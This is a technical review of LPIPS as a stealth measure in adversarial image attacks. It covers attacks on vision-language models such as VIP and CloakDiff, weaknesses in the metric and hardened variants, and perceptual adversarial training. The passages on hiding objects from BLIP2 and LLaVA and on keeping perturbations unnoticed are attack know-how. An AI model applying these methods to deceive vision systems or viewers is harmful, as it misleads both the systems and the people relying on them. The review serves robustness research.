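Lu and colleagues report an LPIPS of 10.85 for CloakDiff's finished images. This is probably 100 times the raw value, since even the unweighted squared form of LPIPS can't exceed 10. The raw distance would then be about 0.11, twice Glaze's limit, though the two may use different versions of LPIPS. The other attacks in the comparison scored between 0.135 and 0.302 on the raw scale, so CloakDiff is probably less visible than they are, but its changes may still be perceptible.

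The protection is partial. Averaged over three models and five private attributes, the models' scores for inferring the attributes fell from 0.31 to 0.19, a drop of about 41%, though the paper's text gives 45%. The recovered photograph has an SSIM of 0.99 with the original, slightly short of the lossless recovery the paper describes, and this falls to 0.83 if the cloaked version goes through JPEG compression.

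Lu and colleagues also report that common defences, including a diffusion-based purifier called DiffPure, barely weaken the cloak. Such tests call for caution, because Hönig and colleagues found that the developers of Mist, who had also claimed resistance to DiffPure, had tested an outdated, low-resolution version, and that a newer version of the purifier worked much better.

Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, hide one object from the model and try to leave the rest of the picture readable. Their loss has two terms, both computed in the target model's image encoder: the attention the encoder gives to the patches showing the object, and the size of the information those patches pass on. In the main tests, neither LPIPS nor any pixel norm limits the perturbation. The attack stops once the model no longer detects the object.

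They tested VIP on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared it with PRM, an earlier attack that they restricted to the same patches. Caption similarity measures how close the model's description of the altered picture is to its description of the original:

| Target model and attack | Object still detected | LPIPS | Caption similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-T5, PRM with its usual limit | 19.6% | 0.005 | 0.11 |
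| BLIP2-T5, VIP with a limit of 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.039 | 0.27 |
| BLIP2-T5, VIP without a limit | 6.1% | 0.097 | 0.30 |
| Instruct-BLIP, PRM with its usual limit | 34.1% | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| Instruct-BLIP, VIP with a limit of 20/255 | 39.6% | 0.039 | 0.29 |
| Instruct-BLIP, VIP without a limit | 10.5% | 0.127 | 0.30 |

Without an L-infinity limit, VIP hides the object much more often than PRM does, but its LPIPS is about 20 to 25 times as high. On Instruct-BLIP, a loose limit of 0.2 cut detection further, to 7.9%, but raised LPIPS to 0.387. With a limit of 20/255, VIP hides the object less often than PRM and still has a much higher LPIPS. VIP's advantage is that the descriptions stay closer to the originals. On a third model, LLaVA, the unlimited version cut detection to 1.7%, with an LPIPS of 0.184. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues note that the noise is easier to see in uniform areas.

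Because LPIPS isn't in the loss, it depends on choices the team made for other reasons. For BLIP2-T5, applying the loss to only the encoder's first layer gave an LPIPS of 0.463, while applying it to the first 24 layers gave 0.097 and hid the object more often. With 32 layers, LPIPS fell to 0.009, but the model still detected the object in 65.4% of the pictures.

The use of LPIPS in the four methods is as follows:

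| Method | Where LPIPS enters | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Glaze | in the loss, as a hinge penalty | limit of 0.05 |
| Nightshade | in the loss, as a hinge penalty | limit of 0.07 |
| CloakDiff | reported afterwards | about 0.11 |
| VIP without a limit | reported afterwards | 0.10 to 0.18 |

### Networks trained to produce perturbations

All four methods run a new search for every image. Nightshade takes 94 seconds per image on a graphics card, and VIP takes one to four minutes, depending on the target model. An attack generator, a network $G$ that takes an image and outputs a perturbation, avoids this search. Once trained, it needs only one forward pass per image and no gradients.

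The attacker trains the generator's parameters $\theta$ on $N$ images. With $x'_k = x_k+G_\theta(x_k)$ for the altered version of image $k$, a typical objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[\ell(x'_k)+\lambda\, d(x_k,x'_k)+\beta\, r(x'_k)\right]$$

The first two terms are the adversarial loss and the LPIPS penalty of a per-image attack. The optional third term, $r$, has weight $\beta$ and comes from a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish altered images from real ones. It is large when the discriminator classifies the image as altered. At each training step, the attacker computes the same pixel gradients as before but passes them back through the generator to adjust $\theta$, then updates the discriminator separately.

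LPIPS and the discriminator reward different kinds of stealth. LPIPS compares the altered image with its original, as a viewer with both pictures would. A discriminator that takes one image at a time scores only whether that image could pass as real, which is closer to Gilmer's idea of a non-suspicious input.

A generator gives less control over LPIPS than a per-image attack does. Its last layer can scale the output to keep pixel changes within 8/255, but no simple output layer can enforce an LPIPS limit. Training also penalizes the average LPIPS, so ten images at 0.05 each get the same penalty as nine at 0.01 and one at 0.41. A hinge penalty on each image would target the outlier during training, but it can't guarantee that a new image will stay within the limit.

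Anyattack, the only attack with a trained generator in Lu's comparison, had the highest LPIPS, at about 0.30. AttackVLM had 0.135. The two attacks differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the generator.

*IDATA* (2026), an attack built on a diffusion model, has LPIPS in the loss as a plain weighted penalty. It processes a main image and an auxiliary one together and minimises

$$-\mathrm{CE}(x')-\mathrm{CE}(u')+\lambda\left(d(x,x')+d(u,u')\right)$$

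where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the target model's cross-entropy loss for the true label and $u$ is the auxiliary image. Unlike the margin loss with $\kappa=0$, the cross-entropy terms keep rewarding larger changes after the label has changed.

### Stability during training

Training a generator can fail in ways that a per-image search can't. Each parameter update changes the perturbations for all images, so an improvement on one can undo progress on another. The generator may also collapse and produce nearly the same output for every input. If there is a discriminator, the generator's objective keeps changing as the discriminator is updated.

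*Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that its generator's encoder, which reads an image of the attacker's target class, didn't learn to extract features when the total loss updated the whole network. The fix was to let one loss update the whole network and the other update only the later parts. The generator uses a pixel limit of 16/255.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) trains a generator of adversarial patches with three losses, including a perceptual loss that compares VGG16 activations, much as LPIPS does. According to the paper, the perceptual loss keeps the patch natural-looking, and another loss, which keeps the patch close to its starting image, stabilises training and prevents collapse.

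*From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) measures how much results vary between training runs with and without a discriminator loss. Its generator attacks vehicles that detect objects together, perturbing the features they share rather than images. On one target, the detection score under attack was 0.769 with the loss and 0.778 without it, a negligible difference (lower means a stronger attack). The standard deviation between runs was 0.049 with the loss and 0.082 without it. The smaller spread might mean steadier training, but a few runs can't establish that.

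None of these experiments removes or varies an LPIPS term in an attack generator, so they don't measure its effect on success rate, image quality or stability. A direct test would train the same generator from several random starts at several values of $\lambda$, then compare the spread in success rates at equal perceptibility.

Ordinary image generation provides some evidence that LPIPS gradients can be useful for training a generator. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) adds a loss that keeps a face generator's output close to that of a slowly updated copy of itself. Averaged over three runs, training converged faster when this loss used LPIPS than when it used L1 (the sum of absolute differences), L2 or multi-scale SSIM, although image quality still fluctuated considerably. However, LPIPS and the main loss both favour realistic faces in that experiment, whereas in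 an attack the LPIPS term usually opposes the adversarial loss.

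## When a low LPIPS hides a visible change

An attack can lower LPIPS by making the altered image look more like the original, or by moving the change to where LPIPS underestimates it. Both reduce the number being minimised, so the optimisation does not favour the first over the second. The evidence that LPIPS matches human judgement comes mostly from blur, compression, warps and other distortions that nobody had tuned to lower LPIPS. The match may not hold for images optimised for low LPIPS.

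LPIPS can give a large distance between images that look almost identical (a false high) or a small distance between images that look clearly different (a false low). A false high loses the attacker a usable image, because the limit or penalty on LPIPS rules out a change that viewers would not have noticed. A false low defeats stealth, because the attacker publishes a visibly changed picture, wrongly reassured by its good score. False highs matter more to a copyright filter that recognises copies by their LPIPS distance, since an invisible change could get a copy past it. Much of the research on the weaknesses of LPIPS is about false highs, so it bears only indirectly on stealth.

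### Producing both errors on purpose

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, produced both errors by attacking the metric alone, with no classifier involved. For false lows, they took a photograph $a$ and an unrelated photograph $b$ and searched for the image $x$ that solves

$$\min_x\;\|x-b\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(a,x)\le\varepsilon$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ is the LPIPS distance between the image $a$ and a slightly noisy copy of it. The search pulls the altered image as far as possible towards a different picture while keeping its LPIPS distance from $a$ at most $\varepsilon$.

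On 30 photographs, the images ended up on average 16.2 times as far from the original in L2 as the noisy copy when VGG was the metric network, and 15.2 times as far with SqueezeNet. The paper gives these figures as multiples of $\varepsilon$, which it defines as an LPIPS distance, but a later test in the paper shows that the unit is the noisy copy's L2 distance from the original. Kettunen and colleagues describe the results as wildly different from the originals, based on the L2 distances and the printed examples. They ran no study with viewers.

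They also reversed the problem to produce false highs, making LPIPS as large as possible within a small L2 limit. The distance rose to 3.12 times the average distance between different photographs in the dataset with VGG, and to 1.74 times with SqueezeNet. So a near-identical copy could have a larger LPIPS distance from the original than an unrelated picture.

Both errors are possible because LPIPS is far more sensitive to some pixel changes than to others. For small changes, the eigenvalues of the matrix $J^\top J$ measure how steeply it rises in different directions. Kettunen and colleagues estimated the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue at about 112 million, averaged over ten images. The squared distance grows with the square of the change, so for the same small LPIPS, a change in the flattest direction can be about

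$$\sqrt{112{,}000{,}000}\approx 10{,}600$$

times as long in L2 as one in the steepest direction. This ratio doesn't by itself make LPIPS wrong, because human vision is also much less sensitive to some changes than to others. The trouble is that the flat directions of LPIPS include changes that people see easily, as the images pulled towards another photograph show.

### Averaging over random transformations

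Kettunen and colleagues also proposed a fix called E-LPIPS, which averages LPIPS over many random transformations. For each evaluation, they apply the same random shift, flip, colour change and shrinking to both images. They also compare the input colours and the activations of every convolutional layer, switch off 1% of the activations at random, and replace max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest activation in each small block, so the others can change without affecting later layers.

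They repeated the false-low attack while adding these parts one group at a time. The attack knew about the transformations and took gradients through them:

| Version of the metric | L2 distance reached, as a multiple of the noisy copy's |
|---|---|
| LPIPS with VGG | 16.3 |
| plus all layers and average pooling | 14.5 |
| plus shifts, rotations and swaps | 10.8 |
| plus colour changes | 6.3 |
| plus shrinking | 4.6 |
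| plus random switching-off (E-LPIPS) | 3.0 |

Each addition helped, but none was enough alone. E-LPIPS also reduced the falsely high distance from 3.12 to 0.63 times the average distance between photographs. It matched human choices on BAPPS 69.2% of the time, between the scores Kettunen and colleagues measured for LPIPS with VGG and with SqueezeNet. Random transformations had already failed as a defence for classifiers, but they suggest that a metric is harder to fool because the attack has to control all the hidden activations instead of just the output.

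When an attack optimises E-LPIPS, one random transformation per step is usually enough, and computing the gradient then takes about 20% longer than with LPIPS. This makes E-LPIPS a practical replacement for LPIPS in the loss, though a factor of 3.0 still allows visible changes. For an accurate final distance, Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 evaluations.

### Reversing a comparison with a small change

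In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested how easily a tiny change to an image reverses a metric's ranking of two images by similarity to a reference. They used 12,227 BAPPS examples in which all five viewers had chosen the same distorted patch as closer to the reference. They altered that patch until the metric ranked it as further away than the other one. The change was at most 0.03 on the −1-to-1 scale, or about four levels out of 255.

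The table covers only examples on which the metric agreed with people before the attack. PGD used each metric's own gradients, and the one-pixel attack searched for a single pixel whose change reversed the ranking. For the last column, Ghildyal and Liu attacked AlexNet LPIPS with a slight warp followed by 20 PGD steps, then tested the same images on other metrics:

| Metric | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel | Reversed by images made for AlexNet LPIPS |
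|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% | 12% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% | 26% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% | 33% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% | – |
| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 66% | 43% |
| E-LPIPS | – | – | 33% |

LPIPS was among the easiest metrics to mislead with an attack, even though it matches human judgments of ordinary distortions more often than L2 or SSIM does. PGD needed an average change of only 1.3 levels (root mean square) to reverse the judgment of AlexNet LPIPS.

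These are false highs, because the attack raises the distance of a patch that people consider close. In an appendix, Ghildyal and Liu also tested the direction that matters for stealth, altering the patch that all five viewers had rejected to bring its LPIPS distance below that of the preferred patch. This was harder than raising the distance, but it still worked on 59.9% of the examples where AlexNet LPIPS had matched the viewers' preference, again with an average change of only about 1.3 levels.

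Ghildyal and Liu didn't ask viewers to compare the patches again after altering them. They relied on the pixel error and their own inspection to judge whether the changes were visible. Such small changes are unlikely to reverse a unanimous preference, but the experiment didn't test this. It also started from patches with plainly visible distortions, whereas a stealthy attack starts from the original image. The experiment shows that LPIPS can understate a visible distortion enough to change a ranking, but Ghildyal and Liu don't report how far LPIPS fell in absolute terms.

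Transfer was much weaker on larger images. On 256-by-256 images from another dataset, PGD images made to attack AlexNet LPIPS reversed 11.4% of the rankings by VGG LPIPS, 4.0% by DISTS and 1.4% by E-LPIPS. Those examples were harder to reverse in general, so the lower rates could be due to the choice of examples as well as the image size.

### Metrics trained to resist attacks

R-LPIPS, the hardened version of LPIPS, learns its channel weights from BAPPS examples in which one patch contains adversarial noise. AlexNet itself stays frozen. Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked one of the two distorted patches with noise of up to 8/255 and measured agreement with human choices. Averaged over the six BAPPS test sets, the scores were:

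| Metric | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 69.8% | 59.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 69.2% | 62.4% |

R-LPIPS scores 2.5 points higher than LPIPS after the attack and 0.6 points lower before it. Both attacked scores are suspiciously high. A metric that always picked the less popular patch would score only about 20%, so an attack that leaves LPIPS at 59.9% did not reverse most of its choices. Ghildyal and Liu reversed 78% with about half the noise, on examples where the viewers were unanimous. The attack on R-LPIPS was probably too weak to show how well it resists attacks.

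A stronger test gives a much worse result. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, altered the reference image instead, with 100 steps of an improved PGD and noise of up to 4/255. Their comparison covers BAPPS and NIGHTS, a set of human choices about pose, layout and similar features of whole pictures:

| Metric | BAPPS before | BAPPS after | NIGHTS before | NIGHTS after |
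|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 73.1% | 0.0% | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| R-LPIPS | 72.8% | 7.0% | 71.6% | 16.2% |
| LipSim | 73.1% | 7.0% | 85.1% | 32.8% |
| R-CLIP, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 74.9% | 30.2% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

R-LPIPS had trained against noise in a distorted patch rather than in the reference, which may explain part of its fall.

Croce and colleagues propose a metric called R-CLIP. They fine-tune CLIP's image encoder so that its output for a noisy image stays close to the original encoder's output for the clean one. R-CLIP then measures the distance between two images by the angle between their encoder outputs. This training made CLIP more resistant to attacks and improved its agreement with people on unaltered images, whereas classifiers usually lose accuracy when trained against attacks.

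LipSim comes with a mathematical guarantee. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, train a network $f$ to imitate DreamSim, but build it from layers that can never enlarge the L2 distance between two inputs. The network's output has length one, and the metric is one minus the cosine similarity of two outputs. For any perturbation $\delta$, it follows that

$$|d(x_1,x_2)-d(x_1+\delta,x_2)|\le\|\delta\|_2$$

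For each NIGHTS example, the guarantee gives a size up to which no change to the reference can alter the metric's choice. Without an attack, the version with the highest certified scores for small changes agrees with people on 82.9% of the examples. It is certain to keep agreeing with them on 66.4% under any change with an L2 norm of up to 0.14, and on 23.5% under any change of up to 0.42. Both norms are far below the L2 norm of about 12 that a limit of 8/255 allows on a 224-by-224 photograph.

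The guarantee prevents false highs, in which a small pixel change causes a large distance. A stealth objective needs visible changes to cause a large enough distance, which the guarantee doesn't ensure. Even a metric that gave zero for every pair of images would satisfy the same inequality.

R-LPIPS has a related problem. Its training makes it give much smaller values than LPIPS to the same noise, so the same limit can allow more noise. Ghazanfari and colleagues ran LPA with a limit of 0.5 under each metric, against a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on LPIPS-limited attacks. Accuracy was 9.8% under the LPIPS limit and 0.2% under the R-LPIPS limit. They take this as evidence that R-LPIPS produces stronger attacks, and call the changes invisible on the basis of sample images. But the attack may simply have changed the pictures more under the R-LPIPS limit.

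Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed it until its CLIP output was as similar as possible to that of a chosen photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result was only adversarial noise, but the metric rated it as similar to the photograph, which is a false low. With R-CLIP, which is trained against attacks, the result showed recognisable content from the photograph. Training against attacks can therefore remove some gross false lows as well as false highs. But the R-CLIP result still looked clearly different from the photograph, and R-CLIP compares a single summary of each whole image, which may miss faint noise that a viewer would see.

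### Whether attacks on classifiers run into these errors

An attacker might object that Kettunen and colleagues set out to make LPIPS fail. They pulled each image towards an unrelated photograph, whereas an attack on a classifier only needs to change the predicted label and may do so long before LPIPS fails badly.

PPGD's best step gives a reason to doubt this. It enlarges whatever small part of the adversarial gradient lies in the flat directions of LPIPS, so the gradient doesn't have to point towards them. The eigenvalues for the steepest and flattest directions differ by a factor of 112 million, so equal parts of the gradient in each would lead to changes 112 million times as large in the flattest. The allowed pixel range would stop such a step. PPGD also only approximates the best step, and its few iterations tend to reach the flattest directions last, so an incomplete search may accidentally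 help stealth.

LPIPS can also be misleadingly low when no separate objective steers the image towards a visible change. Kettunen and colleagues took ten copies of one picture, each with different random noise, and searched for the image with the smallest total squared LPIPS distance to all ten. The result looked even less like the noisy copies than their plain pixel average, which was a clean picture. One would expect the search to find another noisy copy, or perhaps a clean one. With E-LPIPS, the result kept much of the noisy copies' appearance.

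Laidlaw and colleagues' human ratings are the best evidence that LPIPS works as a stealth objective. At an LPIPS limit of 0.5, viewers noticed 9% of the PPGD images and 27% of the LPA images. If the attacks had regularly found errors in LPIPS as gross as those Kettunen and colleagues found, viewers would have noticed nearly all of the images. A smaller viewer study of attacks on image-quality models also supports this view, since optimising an LPIPS term hid changes about as well as optimising an SSIM term.

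The ratings don't rule out moderate errors in LPIPS. LPA's changes may have been more visible than PPGD's partly because LPIPS underestimated them, and not only because LPA used more of the allowed distance. Laidlaw and colleagues write in their introduction that LPA cuts the most robust classifier's accuracy to 2.4% while remaining imperceptible. That accuracy is for the limit of 0.5, where the detection rate was 27%, compared with 4.1% for identical pairs. This is too high to call the changes imperceptible.

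The correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and visibility also leaves open whether optimisation exploits false lows, where LPIPS is low but the change is visible, because only six of its 21 points come from attacks that limit LPIPS. A better test would compare those attacks with the other five types at the same measured LPIPS distance. If optimisation exploits false lows, the changes made by the LPIPS-limited attacks should be more visible than the others. Laidlaw and colleagues released their images and the viewers' answers, so anyone could run this comparison without recruiting new participants.

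Two differences also make it risky to apply these ratings to other attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS without fitted weights, whereas the standard weights ignore about half of AlexNet's channels, which could allow more image changes that barely affect LPIPS. Their attacks also ran for at most 200 steps. A Carlini-Wagner attack that minimises LPIPS for thousands of steps has more opportunity to find the metric's errors. The ratings therefore suggest that gross failures are unlikely for short attacks with a limit around 0.5, but they are weak evidence about long searches that end at a very low LPIPS.

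### Why LPIPS shouldn't score an attack that minimises it

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 altered images that all fool the model and are all equally visible. An accurate metric would give each a distance of 0.10, but LPIPS makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the 1,000 distances will be around

$$0.10-3.24\times0.02\approx0.035$$

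Choosing that image cuts LPIPS by almost two thirds without making the change any less visible. An attack that ignores LPIPS would score about 0.10 for an equally visible change and look three times worse in a table of results. Gradient methods search far more images than this, so the bias could be larger too.

Two results suggest that attacks do inflate their gains on the metric they optimize. Yang and colleagues' SSIM term improved SSIM far more than LPIPS, and the LPIPS stage that Karli and colleagues added to Carlini-Wagner images improved LPIPS far more than L2. Exploiting errors in the optimized metric would produce this pattern, but the pictures may still have looked better, because the second metric is imperfect too.

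The final LPIPS is still worth reporting as a check that the optimisation worked, but evidence of stealth has to come from elsewhere, most directly from human viewers. *SCOOTER* criticises earlier viewer studies of attacks with no norm limit because none gave statistically significant insights. It provides guidance on the number of participants, their pay and equivalence bounds. An equivalence bound is the largest difference in average rating between altered and real images that the researchers will treat as negligible. They have to show that the actual difference lies within this bound. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, since a small study will often miss a real one.

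If none of 50 independent viewers notices a change, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 6%. With 300 viewers, that upper limit falls to about 1%. The test should also include pairs of identical images, to measure how often people report a difference that isn't there.

A metric that the attack did not use is an easier check, provided it makes different errors. In Ghildyal and Liu's results, 43% of the reversals carried over from AlexNet LPIPS to VGG LPIPS, compared with only 12% to L2, so VGG LPIPS may be a poor check on an attack that minimised AlexNet LPIPS. Those figures come from cases where LPIPS was falsely high, and the overlap could differ where it is falsely low. SSIM, DISTS and E-LPIPS would each add some evidence, especially if the researchers choose them before seeing any results.

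An attacker can also include several metric networks in the loss, so that a change has to score low on all of them. This should make it rarer for a visible change to score low, but those networks can then no longer serve as independent checks. A fair report would need another metric or human viewers.

### Colour, frequency and small patches

Other stealth terms do not use a trained network, and their errors are more predictable. PerC-AL's colour formula compares the two images pixel by pixel, so it has none of the hidden flat directions found in AlexNet. Like a pixel norm, though, it ignores neighbouring pixels, so a set of colour changes gets the same total whether the changes form a visible blotch or are scattered over an area of the same colour.

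PerC-AL achieves a lower colour distance than the usual Carlini-Wagner attack, but this evidence is also circular because PerC-AL minimises colour distance. A fair comparison of colour distance with LPIPS would run the same attack with each as the distance term and ask viewers to judge the results at equal success rates.

The frequency-driven attack of 2022 uses an adversarial loss that, as Ghazanfari and colleagues summarise it, makes the altered image less similar to the original and more similar to the least similar image in the same batch. For stealth, the attack keeps its changes in fine detail and away from broad areas of colour. A limit of this kind uses a fixed filter, so an attacker can work out in advance which changes it leaves unrestricted. Fine noise is hard to see in foliage but can stand out against a clear sky, and a filter applied uniformly across the picture treats both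 areas the same.

Small patches expose a weakness of LPIPS that has nothing to do with its network. Because LPIPS averages over positions, a strong change in a small area can have a low total. The unweighted squared form has a maximum of 2 per layer at any position, so if a patch changes a share $p$ of the positions in each of five layers, LPIPS is at most

$$5\times 2p = 10p$$

A 32-by-32 square covers about 2% of a 224-by-224 photograph. If it affected only 2% of the positions in each layer, the LPIPS distance would be at most 0.2, or 0.45 on the unsquared scale, so even a glaring square could stay within the limit of 0.5. In a real network, the deeper layers would raise the distance, because each position in them responds to a wide area of the image and the square therefore affects more than 2% of them.

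An attacker who changes only a small area can reduce this problem by computing LPIPS on a crop around that area. In a 64-by-64 crop, the same square covers a quarter of the crop, so the average dilutes its effect much less.

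## Training classifiers against LPIPS-limited attacks

At every step, adversarial training runs a short attack on the current version of the classifier and teaches it to label the altered images correctly.

Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) trains a classifier against attacks limited by LPIPS distance instead of a pixel norm. Laidlaw and colleagues developed it alongside PPGD and LPA. They wanted a classifier that also resists types of change that were not in its training.

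### The objective and the fast attack

PAT looks for the classifier parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'),\,y)\right]$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training images and their labels. The inner maximum is an attack within the LPIPS limit $\varepsilon$, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces.

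The full Lagrangian attack is too slow to run at every training step, so Laidlaw and colleagues use a reduced version called Fast-LPA. It runs one round of ten steps instead of five rounds. There is no search for the penalty weight, which simply grows during the round:

$$\lambda_t = 10^{\,t/T}$$

With $T=10$ steps, the weight rises from about 1.3 to 10. Fast-LPA also drops the final projection, so some images end up outside the limit. That makes it unsuitable for measuring robustness but does little harm in training. From the formulas in the paper, with three Newton updates for LPA's projection, the cost per image is:

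| Attack, ten steps per round | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 10 |
| Fast-LPA, self-bounded | 21 | 11 |
| Fast-LPA, externally bounded | 31 | 21 |
| LPA, self-bounded | 105 | 55 |

The self-bounded form needs about 1.6 times as many passes as ordinary adversarial training with PGD. The external form needs 2.6 times as many, but the extra passes go through the much smaller AlexNet. Laidlaw and colleagues also save time by attacking only images that the classifier already labels correctly. Self-bounded training took about 12 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and about five days on four cards for ImageNet-100. *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) tries to shorten PAT further by training on a selected subset of the images.

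### Results on ImageNet-100

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their classifiers against five attacks: L-infinity, L2, JPEG coefficients, warping and recolouring, each at the medium strength from their human study. Union accuracy is the share of photographs that a classifier labels correctly under all five. PAT trains on none of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with an LPIPS limit of 0.5 for LPA:

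| Training | Unaltered | Union | L-infinity | L2 | Warping | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 0.5 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 12.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 | 0.5 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | **32.5** | 45.0 | 37.7 | 51.3 | 2.4 |
| PAT with AlexNet | 75.7 | 25.5 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 39.0 | 1.6 |

PAT more than doubles the union accuracy of L2 training, almost entirely because it is more accurate under warping and recolouring. AlexNet-bounded PAT is 16 percentage points ahead of L2 training under warping and about 10 ahead under recolouring. The two are within a point of each other on unaltered photographs and under the L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks. Union accuracy counts only photographs classified correctly under all five attacks, so the L2-trained classifier's union accuracy can't exceed its 22.8% accuracy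 under warping. An LPIPS limit probably lets the training attack use larger warps than an L2 limit does, because warping changes LPIPS distance relatively little.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, from 89.1% to 72.6% for self-bounded PAT. Even the best classifier in the table is only 2.4% accurate under LPA.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 tests leave out the JPEG attack, so union accuracy covers four attacks. The limits are 8/255 for L-infinity and 1 for L2:

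| Training | Unaltered | Union | L-infinity | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8 | 1.0 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 4.0 | 39.5 | 0.3 |
| All four attacks, worst one each time | 84.0 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 1.1 |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.1 | 21.2 | 36.8 | 9.1 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 21.9 | 30.2 | 2.1 |
| PAT with AlexNet | 71.6 | **27.8** | 28.7 | 9.8 |

Self-bounded PAT is about as robust as the classifier trained on all four test attacks and takes a quarter of the time to train. AlexNet-bounded PAT is more robust but mislabels more than a quarter of unaltered pictures, compared with about 5% for an ordinary classifier.

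Manifold regularisation adds a penalty based on the network's activation patterns and uses no attacks in training, yet it almost matches PAT's 9.8% under LPA. The gap is wider under PPGD, where PAT reaches 26.6% and manifold regularisation 8.7%. Ordinary L-infinity training is a better choice than PAT for someone who expects only L-infinity attacks, since it does about 20 points better against them.

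### Why PAT carries over to other attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the distance between original images and versions altered by the five narrow attacks. Pixel norms varied greatly between attack types. An L2 or L-infinity limit loose enough to include the warps would also allow very strong noise, and training on that noise would produce a poor classifier. LPIPS distances varied much less among attacks of similar visibility, so one moderate limit could cover all five.

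Earlier results from Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, support the claim about pixel norms. They trained ImageNet-100 classifiers at various L-infinity limits and tested them on six other attacks, scoring each result relative to a classifier trained on that attack. Raising the limit from 4 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale improved the L-infinity score from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average over the six other attacks from 42.3 to 31.8 and accuracy on unaltered photographs from 83.9% to 70.8%. L2 training carried over better, with a best average of 50.7.

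The part about LPIPS is less certain. A classifier that resisted every image within an LPIPS limit would also resist any warp or noise within it, but PAT doesn't produce one. The AlexNet-bounded classifier for CIFAR-10 was trained with a limit of 1, yet LPA with a limit of 0.5 cuts its accuracy to 9.8%. Many images within the limit still fool it, and ten steps of Fast-LPA during training probably miss many that LPA finds in 200. PAT may work because its training images are similar enough to warped, recoloured and noisy ones, even though it doesn't make the classifier resist every image within the limit.

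Training on larger changes also helps, whichever metric limits them. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with AlexNet-bounded PAT kept 64.5% accuracy under warping, compared with 53.9% for one trained on warping itself. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the warping limit in training, the warping-trained classifier reached 76.1% at the original test strength.

### When the metric network is the classifier in training

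In self-bounded PAT, every parameter update changes the metric as well as the classifier. Adversarial training normally holds the altered image fixed during the update, so distorting the metric does not directly lower the training loss, but the metric can still drift. If the activations become half as responsive to some noise pattern, the same LPIPS limit allows roughly twice as much of that noise, which makes the training attack stronger. The attack gets weaker if the activations become more sensitive to the pattern.

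Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how these distances changed during training. But since LPIPS matched human judgments better than L2 in their study even with an untrained network, the limit reflects human perception to some extent from the first epoch (one pass through the training images).

At the end of CIFAR-10 training, the two metrics had different scales. The test attacks had an average LPIPS distance of 0.88 with a PAT-trained ResNet-50 as the metric network and 1.13 with AlexNet. The team therefore used different training limits:

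| Metric network and limit | Test attacks' average excess over the limit | Unaltered | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self, 0.5 | 76% | 82.4 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| AlexNet, 0.7 | 61% | 80.0 | 16.7 | 4.9 |
| AlexNet, 1 | 13% | 71.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

The paper gives the second excess as about 80%, but the average distance it reports implies 61%. Either way, AlexNet's higher union accuracy disappears when its limit is tightened to 0.7, so the advantage seems to come from the looser limit rather than a steadier metric. AlexNet-bounded training keeps its lead under LPA, but that test favours it by also measuring LPIPS with AlexNet.

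### What the ablations say about stability

Laidlaw and colleagues changed one or two parts of self-bounded PAT at a time and retrained on CIFAR-10. The last column is the average accuracy over the four attacks:

| Version | Unaltered | Union | Warping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit 0.5 | 82.4 | 21.9 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| Steps don't shrink | 82.7 | 17.2 | 39.7 | 48.1 |
| Penalty weight doesn't grow | 85.1 | 8.1 | 27.8 | 42.1 |
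| Neither | 82.1 | 19.6 | 44.8 | 49.2 |
| Attacks every image | 74.5 | 26.8 | 56.6 | 46.6 |
| Projection added | 83.9 | 5.8 | 17.9 | 41.4 |
| Limit of 0.4 | 84.1 | 4.9 | 10.3 | 36.3 |

They conclude that shrinking steps and a growing weight work best together. The version with both does have the highest union accuracy, but the version with neither has the highest average. The version with neither also has higher union accuracy than the versions with only one, which is odd if each part helps by itself. The paper reports one result per version and no spread between runs, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

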